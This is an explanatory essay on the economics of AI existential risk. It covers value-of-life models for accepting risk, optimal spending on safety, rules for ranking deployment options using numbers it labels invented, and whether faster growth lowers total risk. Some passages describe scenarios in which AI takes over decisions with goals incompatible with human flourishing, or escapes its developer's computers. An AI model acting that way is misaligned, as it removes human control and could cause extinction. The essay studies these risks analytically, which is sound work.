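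Repeated gambles are less dangerous in Jones's main version because the value of the future has a maximum of 700, which is the value of a world with infinite consumption and no deaths from illness or accident. If the planner takes each gamble at exactly the highest acceptable risk, the chance of surviving all of them multiplied by the value of the resulting future stays at 325. Since that value can't exceed 700, the chance of survival can't fall below 325/700, or about 46%. This is better than certain extinction, but few people would want a policy that allowed a 54% chance of it.

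### Rich and poor share one risk

Each person has their own v, but everyone faces the same risk of extinction. If γ is 2 and an AI adds 10% a year to consumption at a 1% annual risk of extinction, how long Americans would want to run it depends on how much they consume. Someone who consumes $20,000 a year, half the average, would run it for more than eleven years and accept a total risk of about 11%. The average American would stop after four and a half years. Someone who consumes $80,000 a year would refuse to start, because her v is already 13.

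For the same reason, Jones expects people in poor countries to accept more risk than people in rich ones. He explains in *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from the Stanford economics institute SIEPR, that an extra thousand dollars is worth far more to a poor person.

We can't use the formula to calculate how much more, though, because it gives implausible results at low incomes. With a γ of 2, it implies that life is worse than death for anyone who consumes less than a seventh of the American average, or about $5,700 a year. Billions of people live on less than that, and most of them clearly prefer to be alive. A value of life estimated for the average American may therefore be badly wrong for a farmer in Malawi.

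Jones also assumes that everyone shares equally in the growth. In the extreme scenario that Korinek and colleagues modelled, nearly all the extra output went to owners of capital unless governments redistributed it. If half of humanity got infinite consumption and the other half got only what it would have had without AI, the highest acceptable risk with a γ of 2 would fall from 7.1% to about 3.7%. Redistribution can therefore make an otherwise unacceptable risk acceptable without making the AI any safer.

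In reality, no planner decides for everyone. Jones told SIEPR that the entrepreneurs who design AI may tolerate more risk than the average person. Even with average risk tolerance, they would have a reason to gamble, because a successful company keeps much of the profit while eight billion people share the danger.

A government could correct this by charging companies for the risk they impose. At $10 million a life, a company that released a model with a 0.01% chance of killing everyone would owe about $340 billion for the American population alone. No company could pay that many times, so even a small estimated risk would stop most releases.

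### How much to spend on safety

Jones's first paper is about whether to use a dangerous AI. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that companies will develop it anyway and asks how much society should pay to make it safer. If a statistical life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to the average American, which is more than the country's annual output per person of about $85,000. If the danger is ten or twenty years away, society could spread the cost over that time by spending 5% to 10% of its income each year.

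Covid-19 killed roughly 0.3% of the people it infected, and Americans in effect paid nearly 4% of GDP to limit the deaths, mostly by cutting back on economic activity. If AI is at least as dangerous, a similar sacrifice might be reasonable. It could also take a similar form, since delaying a model's release reduces output just as staying at home did. Jones doesn't want to push the comparison far, because the pandemic was fairly short and nobody has shown that 4% was the right amount.

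The willingness to pay is only part of the calculation, because money spent on safety may achieve little. Jones's rule for the best share of income to spend, s, is

s/(1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is the value of a person's remaining years divided by a year's consumption, here $10 million divided by $56,000, or about 180. (Jones uses a higher figure for consumption here than in the earlier paper.) With an effectiveness of 0.01 and a risk of 1%, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8%. Society should then spend a little under 2% of its income.

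In his main calculation, the risk over the next ten years is 1%, and spending could at most halve it. Spending a full year's GDP would achieve half of that possible reduction. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for a decade, which cuts the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The best spending rate falls to 8.3% if the initial risk is only 0.5%, and to 5.9% if spending could remove no more than a fifth of the risk. These figures count only people alive today. Giving some weight to one future generation raises the main estimate from 15.8% to 29.5%.

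As spending on reducing extinction risk becomes more effective, the best amount to spend rises and then falls. It is 7.2% of GDP if a year's GDP would buy 20% of the possible reduction in risk. It peaks at some intermediate level of effectiveness, then falls to 12.5% if a year's GDP would buy 80%, because society then gets most of the possible safety for less money.

Jones also ran ten million simulations with randomly chosen values for the risk, the effectiveness of spending, the value of life and the time available. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP a year. It was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%. Zero was best when the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it. For example, changing the initial risk in the main calculation from 1% to 0.1% reduces the best amount to zero.

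The 65% is the share of Jones's assumed cases in which large spending makes sense, not the probability that it does. Nobody has measured how much safety another billion dollars would buy, so the simulations treat every level of effectiveness between almost useless and almost perfect as equally likely. Even so, current spending is probably too low. Growiec and Prettner, two economists who study the same trade-off, cite an estimate that the world spent around $50 million on reducing catastrophic AI risk in 2020. Even if spending had risen a hundredfold since then, it would be far below one percent of American GDP, which is about $300 billion.

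### A planner who almost always refuses

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach much more cautious conclusions than Jones. They consider transformative AI, which could do every economically valuable task better than people. They argue that growth would explode only if such an AI took over the important decisions, because slow human decision-makers would otherwise hold the economy back. Their scenarios depend on four questions:

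- Does transformative AI arrive?
- If it arrives, does it take over?
- If it takes over, are its goals incompatible with human flourishing from the start?
- If its goals are compatible at first, do they later go wrong in a way that nobody can correct?

If the answer to either of the first two questions is no, humanity avoids this danger but also misses the growth explosion. If AI takes over and its goals stay compatible with ours, people get extraordinary wealth. In the remaining cases they die out or permanently lose control of their future. Writing p₁ to p₄ for the probabilities of a yes to each question, the chance of catastrophe is

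p₁ × p₂ × (p₃ + (1 − p₃) × p₄)

For example, if transformative AI has an 80% chance of arriving, a 50% chance of then taking over, and a 10% chance of going wrong at each of the last two steps, where either failure is catastrophic, the chance of catastrophe is 7.6%.

An AI's goals might ignore people altogether, so that it used up the energy and materials they need. Its goals might instead include most of what people want but omit something essential, such as fresh water. Fast growth might have side effects that accumulate until they become deadly. An AI that ran the whole economy could also stop working, leaving people unable to operate the machines they depend on.

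Growiec and Prettner then ask when a planner should prefer this gamble to ordinary growth of 1.75% a year. In their main case, AI raises growth to 30%, the planner discounts the future by 3% a year, and γ is 1.5.

| Danger | When the planner accepts transformative AI |
|---|---|
| Certain extinction at a later date | Extinction comes at least 196 years after the takeover |
| A single risk of extinction at the takeover | The risk is below 0.28% |
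| A 0.003% risk at the takeover and another risk 50 years later | The later risk is below 1.2% |
| A risk that keeps rising as consumption grows | Never |

The 0.28% is far below anything in Jones's results, mostly because a year of life is worth much more in Growiec and Prettner's model. They measure wellbeing from the minimum a person needs to survive. Their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum, so someone who consumes $47,000 a year could survive on about $1 a year. With a γ of 1.5, a year of life is worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with 6 in Jones's model. For the average American in Jones's calculation, this makes a year of life worth roughly $17 million instead of $250,000.

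Setting the value of a year of life at Jones's 6, while keeping the other assumptions, raises the highest acceptable risk from 0.28% to about 16%. So the finding that a realistic planner would reject almost any risky AI depends on a value of life about seventy times the one American agencies use. Someone who thinks those agencies greatly undervalue life could defend that value, but the choice deserves more attention than the headline result.

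Growiec and Prettner's findings about safety spending are less open to this objection because they use a γ of 1, which makes a year of life worth about 11 years of consumption. A planner with this γ would accept a takeover with a 45% risk of immediate extinction, but would also give up 87.5% of consumption every year to remove a 10% risk. That sacrifice is smaller than it sounds because consumption is growing by 30% a year, so living on an eighth of it sets people back by only about seven years. If AI produced much slower growth, the same sacrifice would hurt far more.

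The economists therefore agree more about safety spending than about whether to build the AI. Growiec and Prettner's planner would give up at least 10% of consumption a year even with the low risks they attribute to Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who doubts the danger.

### How far to trust the price

Jones made up the annual risks of 1% and 2% in his first model. His second model instead calculates the highest acceptable risk, which anyone can compare with their own estimate, but the comparison may not settle whether to accept the AI. The median AI researcher in the 2023 survey put the risk at 5%, almost exactly the 4.9% that Jones's planner would accept for fast growth with a γ of 2. The forecasters who gave a median of 0.38% would easily approve the same AI. Someone who thought the risk was 25% would reject it unless it also greatly lengthened lives.

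The price is also uncertain. If a statistical life is worth $5 million instead of $10 million, the 4.9% becomes about 9%, and at $15 million it becomes about 3%. The benefits are just as speculative as the risks, since no large economy at the technological frontier has sustained growth of 10% a year. Jones assumed that rate partly to give AI the benefit of the doubt. His first model also favors AI by assuming that consumption wouldn't grow without it.

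A further problem is that γ describes both how much people dislike risk and how willing they are to let their consumption vary over time. Someone could hate gambling with her life but be happy to live frugally now and richly later. Growiec and Prettner acknowledge that their model can't separate the two attitudes, and Jones's model has the same limitation.

A deeper objection is that the method counts extinction only as eight billion individual deaths. In Jones's model, a 10% chance that everyone dies is as bad as the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person has a 10% chance of dying either way. He notes that many people think the two are different, and that a model reflecting this could be more cautious. One possible reason for the difference, drawn from Parfit's comparison of two wars, is that humanity can rebuild only if some people survive.

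Growiec and Prettner examine this difference in *The Paradox of Doom* (2025). Parents who care about their children can partly make up for the risk of their own death, because something they value will outlive them, but extinction would kill the children too. Evolution may also have given people different attitudes to the two risks. A population that loses a random tenth of its members in every generation can survive indefinitely if the others have enough children. One that faces a 10% chance of total extinction in every generation has about a 0.5% chance of lasting fifty generations. Natural selection should therefore favour more caution about risks that everyone shares, and a price based on the wages of miners and roofers would not include that extra caution.

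The price is still useful as a minimum estimate of what avoiding extinction is worth, provided $10 million is a fair value for a life. Anything else that people value about humanity's survival should be added to it. In most of Jones's simulations, the minimum is high enough to justify much more spending on safety. It is a weaker basis for approving a dangerous AI, because a risk that looks acceptable when one counts only individual deaths may be unacceptable when one also counts the other things people value about survival.

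Jones says he wanted to find out which assumptions matter, and that his results are neither predictions nor recommendations. His main models also leave out the possibilities that growth itself might lower the risk, for example by paying for better defences, and that safety research might lower it if society waited. Jones suggests that the best policy may be to hold back the AI until research can't reduce the risk any further, and only then to compare the remaining risk with the benefits. Houlden (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, extends the model to allow for such pauses.

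## How the four rules rank the same deployment choices

A pause is only one way to handle a dangerous AI, and the four rules disagree about which way is best. Suppose a rich country has five options for a new generation of AI systems:

- Immediate release: anyone may use the systems for any purpose from the first day.
- Tested release: developers must finish safety tests, and then anyone may use the systems.
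- Closed occupations: developers release the systems quickly and without the tests, but the law reserves many occupations for humans.
- Selected fields: developers finish the tests, and then only certain fields, such as medical research, may use the systems.
- Halt: nobody may use the systems.

| Option | Growth per year | Resources after 30 years | Risk of catastrophe | Chance of survival | Adults in work after 5 years |
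|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate release | 6% | 5.7 | 8% | 92% | 70% |
| Tested release | 5.5% | 5.0 | 3% | 97% | 72% |
| Closed occupations | 3% | 2.4 | 7% | 93% | 79% |
| Selected fields | 4% | 3.2 | 1.5% | 98.5% | 76% |
| Halt | 2% | 1.8 | 1% | 99% | 80% |

These numbers are all invented. The risk is the probability of existential catastrophe over the thirty years. Resources are a multiple of today's, so growth of 6% a year gives 1.06^30, or about 5.7. The last column covers people aged 25 to 54, about 80% of whom have jobs in the United States today.

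The growth rates are high but not absurd. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports that, if AI progress is rapid, economists' median forecast for US growth in 2050 is 3.5% a year, with an 80% range from 1% to 7%. In that scenario, they also expect the share of adults in the labour force to fall by 3.5 percentage points by 2030, so a ten-point fall in employment within five years is much worse than their forecast.

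The risks are harder to check. In mid-2026, Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asked AI experts how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe by 2050 that killed more than a tenth of the world's people within a five-year period. The median forecast was 1% if AI progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid. Humanity could recover from many disasters of that size, so the experts would presumably give lower figures for existential catastrophe.

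### Why closing occupations loses on both resources and survival

The tested release option leaves people with about twice the resources that the closed occupations option does, and a better chance of survival. The selected fields option also beats closed occupations on both goals, so closed occupations is dominated. The other four options form the Pareto frontier, because each one beats every other option on either resources or safety.

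Closing occupations to AI does badly because it gives up output without removing the dangerous systems. California has done this in several laws, including a 2026 law that requires California State University faculty to be human (Senator Sabrina Cervantes, *Cervantes’ Bill to Prevent California State University Faculty from Being Replaced*). *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US* (Merchant, 2026) reports that another law applies the same rule to public school employees and contractors. *Newsom Signs First-in-the-Nation AI Worker and Consumer Protections* (2026) adds that lawyers may not hand core legal work, such as drafting briefs, to AI. There may be good reasons for all of these laws, but they don't make a model less able to help someone design a virus.

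If resources and survival both get some positive weight, a dominated option can never have the best total. *CENTRY* (2026), a mathematical model for regulating AI, includes a proof of the same result for three goals: accurate predictions, low excess risk and low regulatory cost. If a regulator gives every goal some positive weight and picks the option with the best total, that option is always on the frontier, because any option that dominated it would have a better total.

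Closed occupations would reach the frontier only with growth above 5.5%, a risk below 1.5%, or growth above 4% together with a risk below 3%.

### What each rule chooses

| Rule | First choice | Second choice |
|---|---|---|
| Protect jobs | Halt | Closed occupations |
| Build the most long-run resources | Immediate release | Tested release |
| Reach three times today's resources as safely as possible | Selected fields | Tested release |
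| Grow with a risk of at most 5% | Tested release | Selected fields |
| Grow with a risk of at most 2% | Selected fields | Halt |
| Price the risk, γ = 1 | Tested release | Immediate release |
| Price the risk, γ = 2 | Tested release | Selected fields |
| Price the risk, γ = 3 | Selected fields | Tested release |

The jobs rule ranks the five options in reverse order of growth because the example assumes that faster growth always puts more people out of work within five years. The order might differ after thirty years, since new work can replace lost jobs, as it did after AT&T mechanised its telephone exchanges.

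Someone who cares only about resources prefers immediate release even after allowing for the chance that nobody survives to use them. Multiplying resources by the chance of survival gives 5.3 for immediate release and 4.8 for tested release. This calculation treats each doubling of income as worth more than the last, an assumption that γ corrects.

The sufficiency rule uses a floor of three times today's resources and assumes that everyone's income grows in proportion. At that floor, a person now living on $1 a day would reach the World Bank's poverty line of $3. Closed occupations and halt don't triple resources within thirty years. The other three choices do. Selected fields is the safest of them but also the slowest, taking 28 years, while tested release takes between 20 and 21. A rule that gave weight to poverty in the 2040s might therefore rank tested release higher.

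The choice also depends on where the floor is. A floor of 1.5 times today's resources would favour halt, and a floor of four times would favour tested release. How the growth is shared matters as much. If poor people had a 92% chance of getting their share under tested release but only 90% under selected fields, tested release would score higher, at 89.2% to 88.7%.

This rule has supporters. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* that developing advanced AI in an economy built around growth worsens AI's social, environmental and existential risks. They would replace maximising with "satisficing", or aiming for enough, and would favour AI tools over AI agents. Selected fields is the closest of the five options to what they want, though they would probably object to a floor that requires the economy to triple.

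Under a risk limit, the choice changes only when the limit crosses an option's risk. The choice is tested release for any limit from 3% up to 8%, and selected fields for any limit from 1.5% up to 3%. Only halt qualifies between 1% and 1.5%, and no option qualifies below 1%.

The price rule scores each option by multiplying a measure of wellbeing, the value of a year of life, by the chance of survival. With Jones's figures, a year at c times today's consumption is worth 6 + ln c when γ is 1, 7 − 1/c when γ is 2, and 6.5 − 1/(2c²) when γ is 3. When γ is 2, tested release scores 0.97 × (7 − 1/4.98), or 6.595. For simplicity, the calculation assumes everyone has the level of resources reached after thirty years and ignores the years before.

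| Option | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate release | 7.128 | 6.280 | 5.966 |
| Tested release | **7.378** | **6.595** | 6.285 |
| Closed occupations | 6.405 | 6.127 | 5.966 |
| Selected fields | 7.069 | 6.591 | **6.356** |
| Halt | 6.528 | 6.383 | 6.284 |

With a γ of 2, tested release ranks first, but by a margin too small to rely on. Raising its risk from 3% to 3.1% would put selected fields ahead, and so would raising γ from 2 to 2.04. The gap between these two and the other options is much larger. Immediate release falls to fourth place, below halt, because becoming nearly six times as rich adds only 14% to the value of a year of life.

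### Changing the numbers

Experts disagree about AI risk by much more than a tenth of a percentage point, so a useful test is to multiply every risk in the example by the same number.

| Risk of every option | Best at γ = 1 | Best at γ = 2 | Best at γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth as high | Immediate release | Tested release | Tested release |
| Half as high | Tested release | Tested release | Selected fields |
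| As in the example | Tested release | Tested release | Selected fields |
| Twice as high | Tested release | Selected fields | Selected fields |
| Five times as high | Selected fields | Selected fields | Halt |

Immediate release ranks first only when the risks are very low and γ is 1. Halt ranks first only when γ is 3 and the risks are very high, with a 40% chance that immediate release ends civilisation. Closed occupations never ranks first, because scaling all the risks up or down doesn't change which options are safer.

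Fixed limits are more sensitive to these changes. If the risks are a tenth as large, even the 2% limit allows immediate release, because the risk of immediate release is then 0.8%. If the risks are twice as large, the same limit allows only a halt. An official who sets a limit therefore needs better risk estimates than one who uses a price, at least in this example.

The price rule is less sensitive to growth. If AI added only half as much to growth (4% a year under immediate release instead of 6%, and still 2% under halt), the rule's best option would change only for a γ of 2, where selected fields would narrowly beat tested release. The sufficiency rule's choice would also change, from selected fields to tested release, because selected fields would no longer triple resources within thirty years.

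Economists disagree a lot about growth. In the working paper behind the economic survey, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) found that experts disagreed about the long-run economy mainly because they had different views of how highly capable AI would affect it, and less because they disagreed about how fast AI would improve.

Their forecasts can also replace some of the invented numbers in the comparison. The median economist expects growth of 2.5% a year overall and 3.5% if AI progress is rapid. An extra percentage point of growth each year for thirty years would justify about 4 percentage points of extra extinction risk with a γ of 1, 1.8 points with a γ of 2, and 0.8 with a γ of 3. The AI experts' forecasts for 2050 imply that rapid progress adds 4 percentage points to the risk of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity. With a γ of 2, rapid progress would therefore be worth the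 risk only if fewer than about 45% of those catastrophes were existential, even ignoring the harm from the rest.

In the example, testing before release cuts the risk from 8% to 3% and lowers growth by half a percentage point a year. Testing would still be worthwhile if it cut the risk only to 6.2% with a γ of 1, or to 7.6% with a γ of 2. If testing didn't reduce the risk, immediate release would be better because it would bring more growth at the same risk.

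There is some evidence that precautions would help. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of 272 AI experts, who rated 24 kinds of risk from AI. They gave 18 of them more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if everyone carried on as usual, but only five if developers and governments took practical precautions. One of those five was inequality and unemployment, which the survey treats as a single risk. A catastrophe could be as small as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, so we can infer little from the survey about how far precautions reduce the risk of extinction.

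Economic modelling suggests that the benefit depends on the productivity of safety research, which nobody has measured. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a company that divides its computing power among customers, research on more capable AI and research on safety. At full speed, the company has a 75% chance of losing control of its AI, a figure based on the views of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If the company instead spends its first months entirely on safety research, its computing power keeps growing in the meantime. It can then follow its original research schedule with a smaller share of its computers and use the spare ones for more safety research.

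In one version of this plan, the chance of catastrophe falls to 8% even if safety research is only just productive enough for the company to meet its limits on monthly risk and on delay. Customers lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years, including everything from the first two years. If safety research is any less productive, the plan breaks at least one of the limits. A government that chose tested release without knowing how productive safety research is would be guessing how long the tests should take.

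### When protecting jobs is not dominated

Closing occupations might lower the risk, because AI companies would lose customers and have less money to train the next generation of models. If this cut the risk under closed occupations from 7% to 1.2%, the option would join the frontier, with a better chance of survival than selected fields and more resources than halt.

It would still rarely come first. A risk limit between 1.2% and 1.5% would select it, but the price rule would not at a γ of 1, 2 or 3. At a γ of 4, it would beat selected fields by 6.234 to 6.229. The closures would also have to be very broad to have this effect, since AI companies can afford to lose the market for replacing professors at California State University.

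Someone may value jobs in themselves, for the standing and routine they give people. The Forecasting Research Institute's survey of economic forecasts suggests that many voters do, since 57% of the American public supported a job guarantee, compared with 14% of economists. If employment is added as a third goal, the closed occupations option is no longer dominated, because only the halt option keeps more people in work, and it leaves them with fewer resources.

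But being undominated is a weak test. When a government adds up the three goals with fixed weights, the closed-occupations option ranks first only if one percentage point of employment counts at least ten times as much as one percentage point in the chance that civilisation survives. I doubt many union members would accept that weighting, since the catastrophe would kill them too.

A government that valued jobs this highly could close the same occupations and also test the systems. Suppose that, as before, testing lowers annual growth by half a percentage point and cuts the risk by the same proportion. Resources after thirty years would then be 2.1 times today's instead of 2.4, but the risk would fall from 7% to 2.6%, and 79% of adults would still be in work. Most of the risk under the policy of closing occupations comes from skipping the tests, which does not protect jobs.

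Economists can also argue for slowing automation without treating jobs as a goal. *Inefficient Automation* (Beraja and Zorzi, 2022) models workers who need time to find new jobs and can't borrow enough to live on in the meantime. Firms automate too fast because they ignore this. In the model, a government that slows automation raises welfare by 4%, and doing so still helps when unemployment benefits are generous. Resources after thirty years don't capture this gain, because it comes from sparing people hardship in the first few years.

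But that is an argument for a slower start, and permanently closing an occupation goes much further. Lehr and Restrepo (2024), in *Optimal Gradualism*, calculate that the best policy is to tax automation technologies at 5% to 10% and then phase the tax out. If such a tax held growth in the example at 2% for two years before tested release raised it to 5.5%, resources after thirty years would be 4.7 times today's, compared with 5.0 times without the tax and 2.4 times under closed occupations.

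A government could instead close fields according to how much harm AI could do in them, whatever the effect on jobs. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study an economy in which each sector can switch to a new technology that might turn out to have harmful uses, and some sectors that switch cannot switch back. The longer the economy goes without a disaster, the less likely one seems, so the best policy is to start with the sectors where misuse would do least damage and add the others later. Firms left to themselves may choose a different order. For example, AI that spreads disinformation could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media companies. If the government can't set a separate tax for each sector, banning the technology in the most dangerous ones until the risk has fallen may still improve welfare.

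This supports selected fields over closed occupations, but the model assumes that society learns about the danger at the same rate however many sectors use the technology. If people learn mostly from use, keeping AI out of most fields also delays the evidence that would justify letting it in. The model also treats disasters as large economic losses that depend on which sectors have adopted the technology. A system that escaped from its developer's computers would be dangerous whether or not hospitals and banks were allowed to use it. If most of the risk is of this kind, limiting AI to selected fields might leave the risk at 3%, the same as under tested release. Tested release would then dominate selected fields, and an official with a 2% limit would have to choose a halt.

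## Whether faster growth raises or lowers the total risk of catastrophe

In the comparison of five options, halting AI carried the lowest risk, a 1% chance of catastrophe over thirty years. But after those thirty years, a world that halted AI would still have nuclear weapons and laboratories able to make new viruses. If each later thirty-year period also carried a 1% risk, the total would pass the 3% risk of tested release after about 90 years and approach 10% after 300. If tested release led within thirty years to a world without such dangers, halting would be the riskier choice in the long run.

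Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue more generally that someone who cares only about long-run survival should often welcome faster progress in technology as a whole, as long as governments regulate it well. If they are right, growth and survival conflict less often than the five options suggested.

### Less time at each dangerous level

The chance of surviving forever is e^(−X), where X is cumulative risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner begin with state risk, which accumulates for as long as the world stays at a given level of technology. For example, countries that keep nuclear missiles on alert run some risk of an accidental war every year, even if no one invents anything new.

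If all risk is of this kind, we can find X by multiplying the hazard rate at each level of technology by the time the world spends there, and adding up the levels:

X = ∫ δ(A) / s(A) dA

Here δ(A) is the hazard rate at technology level A, and s(A) is the speed at which technology passes through that level. Doubling the speed at every level halves X. In a hypothetical example, a world must pass through three levels before it is safe.

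| Level | Hazard rate per year | Years at normal speed | Added to X | Years at double speed | Added to X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 50 | 0.05 | 25 | 0.025 |
| 2 | 0.3% | 50 | 0.15 | 25 | 0.075 |
| 3 | 0.1% | 50 | 0.05 | 25 | 0.025 |
| Total | | 150 | 0.25 | 75 | 0.125 |

Faster growth raises the chance of survival from 78% to 88%, but people reach the most dangerous level after 25 years instead of 50. In year 30 their hazard rate is three times what it would have been with slower growth, so they may well think that speeding up was a mistake.

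A short burst of faster growth raises the chance of long-run survival only modestly. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's illustration, the hazard rate today is 0.1% a year and the chance of long-run survival is about 65%. Jumping ten years ahead raises that chance by 0.7 percentage points.

They also consider the reverse, a disaster that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The hazard rate might be lower for a while, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again. If technology stopped for good at any level with some risk, a catastrophe would be certain to happen eventually. The same is true if later technology never became safe enough, and a temporary acceleration would not change that. With state risk alone, then, moving faster along the same path either improves the chance of survival or leaves it unchanged.

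### Risk from each new step

Transition risk comes from moving to a new level of technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's examples are research at a frontier virology lab and building an AI "with unknown but immediate impact". Jones's models of AI contain only this kind of risk, so stopping is perfectly safe in them.

Suppose a civilisation will take ten steps, each with a 1% chance of ending it. Its chance of surviving all ten is 90.4%, whether the steps take ten years or a hundred. Slowing down doesn't improve that chance unless the civilisation stops before the last step or learns something that makes the later steps safer.

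Steps may also become more dangerous when people rush them. A developer who starts training a new AI system before anyone has finished studying the last one may repeat a mistake that another six months of study would have revealed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner describe this with an exponent, ζ (zeta). The hazard rate is proportional to speed raised to the power ζ, but each step takes less time at higher speed, so the risk per step is proportional to speed raised to the power ζ − 1. If ζ is 1, speed doesn't change the total transition risk. If ζ is 2, doubling the speed doubles it. If ζ is 0.5, doubling the speed cuts it by 29%, which might happen if one set of precautions could cover several experiments.

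### The safest growth rate

A world with both kinds of risk can move too slowly or too fast. Suppose that state risk is 0.1% a year until technology has advanced about 7.4-fold, and that the danger is then over. This takes 100 years at 2% growth but only 40 years at 5%, so total state risk is 0.002/g, where g is the growth rate. Suppose also that rushed steps are disproportionately dangerous, with a ζ of 2, and that total transition risk is 0.8g. Then

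X = 0.002/g + 0.8g

| Growth per year | State risk | Transition risk | X | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.200 | 0.008 | 0.208 | 81.2% |
| 2% | 0.100 | 0.016 | 0.116 | 89.0% |
| 5% | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.080 | 92.3% |
| 10% | 0.020 | 0.080 | 0.100 | 90.5% |
| 20% | 0.010 | 0.160 | 0.170 | 84.4% |

The safest growth rate is 5%. Any slower rate gives people fewer resources and a lower chance of survival. A government whose economy grew at 2% could improve both by speeding up to 5%. It would need a risk limit, or a rate for trading risk against resources, only to decide how far above 5% to go. Even 12.5% growth would be no more dangerous than 2%.

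Steps that carry the same risk at any speed would lower the chance of survival in every row but leave the safest rate at 5%.

These numbers are invented, and the safest growth rate depends heavily on them. If rushing were four times as dangerous (3.2g instead of 0.8g), the safest rate would be 2.5%. If it were sixteen times as dangerous, the safest rate would be 1.25%, which is below the long-run growth rate of American output per person, about 2% a year. Nobody has measured how dangerous rushing is for technology as a whole.

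In the December 2025 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that the safest growth rate is typically positive and "may easily be high", and that consumption and survival do not conflict below it. According to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter, the safest rate is above zero as long as there is any state risk. This rules out permanent stagnation as the safest option, but it doesn't show that the world should grow faster than it does now, since even a rate of 0.1% is above zero.

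### Why risk might rise and then fall

In the invented world, the danger ended once technology had advanced far enough. That assumption needs a reason, since new technology has arguably made the world more dangerous over the past century. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that people spend more on safety as they get richer, for the same reason that people in Jones's model become less willing to accept extinction risk as their incomes rise.

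Risk may therefore rise at first, while people are poor enough to accept new dangers for higher living standards, and fall later, when they are rich enough to be careful. Economists call this pattern a Kuznets curve, after Simon Kuznets, who suggested that inequality rises and then falls as a country develops. Others have applied the idea to pollution.

In the December 2024 version, a planner chooses x, the share of possible consumption that people actually enjoy. The rest goes on safety, either as spending or as the output lost when a government bans a risky product. If A is the level of technology, people consume A × x, and the hazard rate is

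δ = k × A^α × x^β

where k is a constant, α measures how strongly technology raises risk and β measures how strongly sacrifices lower it. Their simulation uses an α of 1 and a β of 2. If technology doubles and people consume all the gains, the hazard rate doubles. If they keep their consumption the same and put all the gains into safety, x falls by half and the hazard rate falls by half too.

The simulated planner starts with no safety measures. The hazard rate climbs from 0.1% today to about 0.16% in 25 years, when the planner starts giving up consumption for safety, and then declines. Eventually it falls by 0.4% a year, while technology grows by 2% a year and consumption by only 0.8%. Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose their numbers partly to make the curve easy to see, so the 25 years is not a forecast. In a variant of the model, safety spending starts small and increases while risk is still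 rising, which fits the last century better.

Faster growth helps reduce the risk of catastrophe by bringing forward the time when people are rich enough to be careful. It can also make them more careful immediately, since a government that expects a prosperous future has more to lose.

The result needs several conditions:

- γ must be above 1, so that extra consumption loses its value fast enough as people get richer. If γ is exactly 1, the hazard rate falls, but too slowly for cumulative risk to stay finite. If γ is below 1, the hazard rate never falls to zero.
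- β must be greater than α. Otherwise even a society that put all its gains into safety couldn't reduce the danger without consuming less and less.
- Safety spending must have diminishing returns, which means a β above 1.
- Technology must keep growing fast enough. Steady percentage growth is sufficient, but adding the same amount every year is not.
- Governments must weigh the costs and benefits of safety correctly. They may discount the future, as the simulated planner does by 2% a year.
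- An acceleration must speed up all technologies together.

Good policy can also change the effect of speed on transition risk. Once the planner has begun to make sacrifices, the value of ζ below which a brief acceleration lowers risk rises from 1 to 1 + β/(γ − 1), which is 5 with the simulation's numbers. But this relies on safety measures that cover many experiments at once, such as testing a city's wastewater for new viruses. Protective equipment doesn't do this, because every laboratory needs its own. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that other plausible models would probably give a different answer.

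### What changed after 2020

Aschenbrenner's original paper, which he first drafted in 2019 and revised in 2020, reached a similar conclusion with a different model. Researchers in the model could invent either consumption technology, which made the world more dangerous, or safety technology. Economic growth came from a rising population, so faster economic growth meant faster population growth. Aschenbrenner also warned that catastrophe might be unavoidable if risk increased steeply with the size of the economy and research became much harder over time.

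In the newer version, technology advances at a given rate, and the planner decides only how much consumption to give up for safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also added the analysis of transition risk and the argument about time spent at each level, which holds without a planner.

Growth makes people safer in the model largely because it brings severe regulation sooner, so none of this is an argument against regulation. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) even draws the opposite practical lesson from this kind of model. If a rich society would choose to give up growth for a better chance of survival, safety may already deserve more attention than faster growth.

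### War and rivalry

Carl Shulman, who studies catastrophic risk, objected to the first draft in a forum discussion, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*. He argued that countries could easily have both high consumption and low risk if they had solved the problems of war and rivalry. Otherwise, getting richer may not help, because a government that fears conquest will keep building dangerous weapons no matter how well its people live. The history of nuclear weapons partly supports his argument. The American stockpile peaked in the late 1960s, but the Soviet Union kept adding warheads for about two more decades. The world total fell sharply only as the Cold War ended, a change that owed more to politics than to rising incomes.

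Rivalry can even reverse the argument about speed if the danger ends on a certain date rather than at a certain level of technology. Suppose that rival countries need thirty years to negotiate a treaty that ends the danger, however fast technology advances, and that the hazard rate starts at 0.1% a year and grows in proportion to technology. Stopping technological growth is then the safest choice, with a 97.0% chance of reaching the treaty, compared with 96.0% if technology grows by 2% a year, 93.3% at 5% and 82.6% at 10%.

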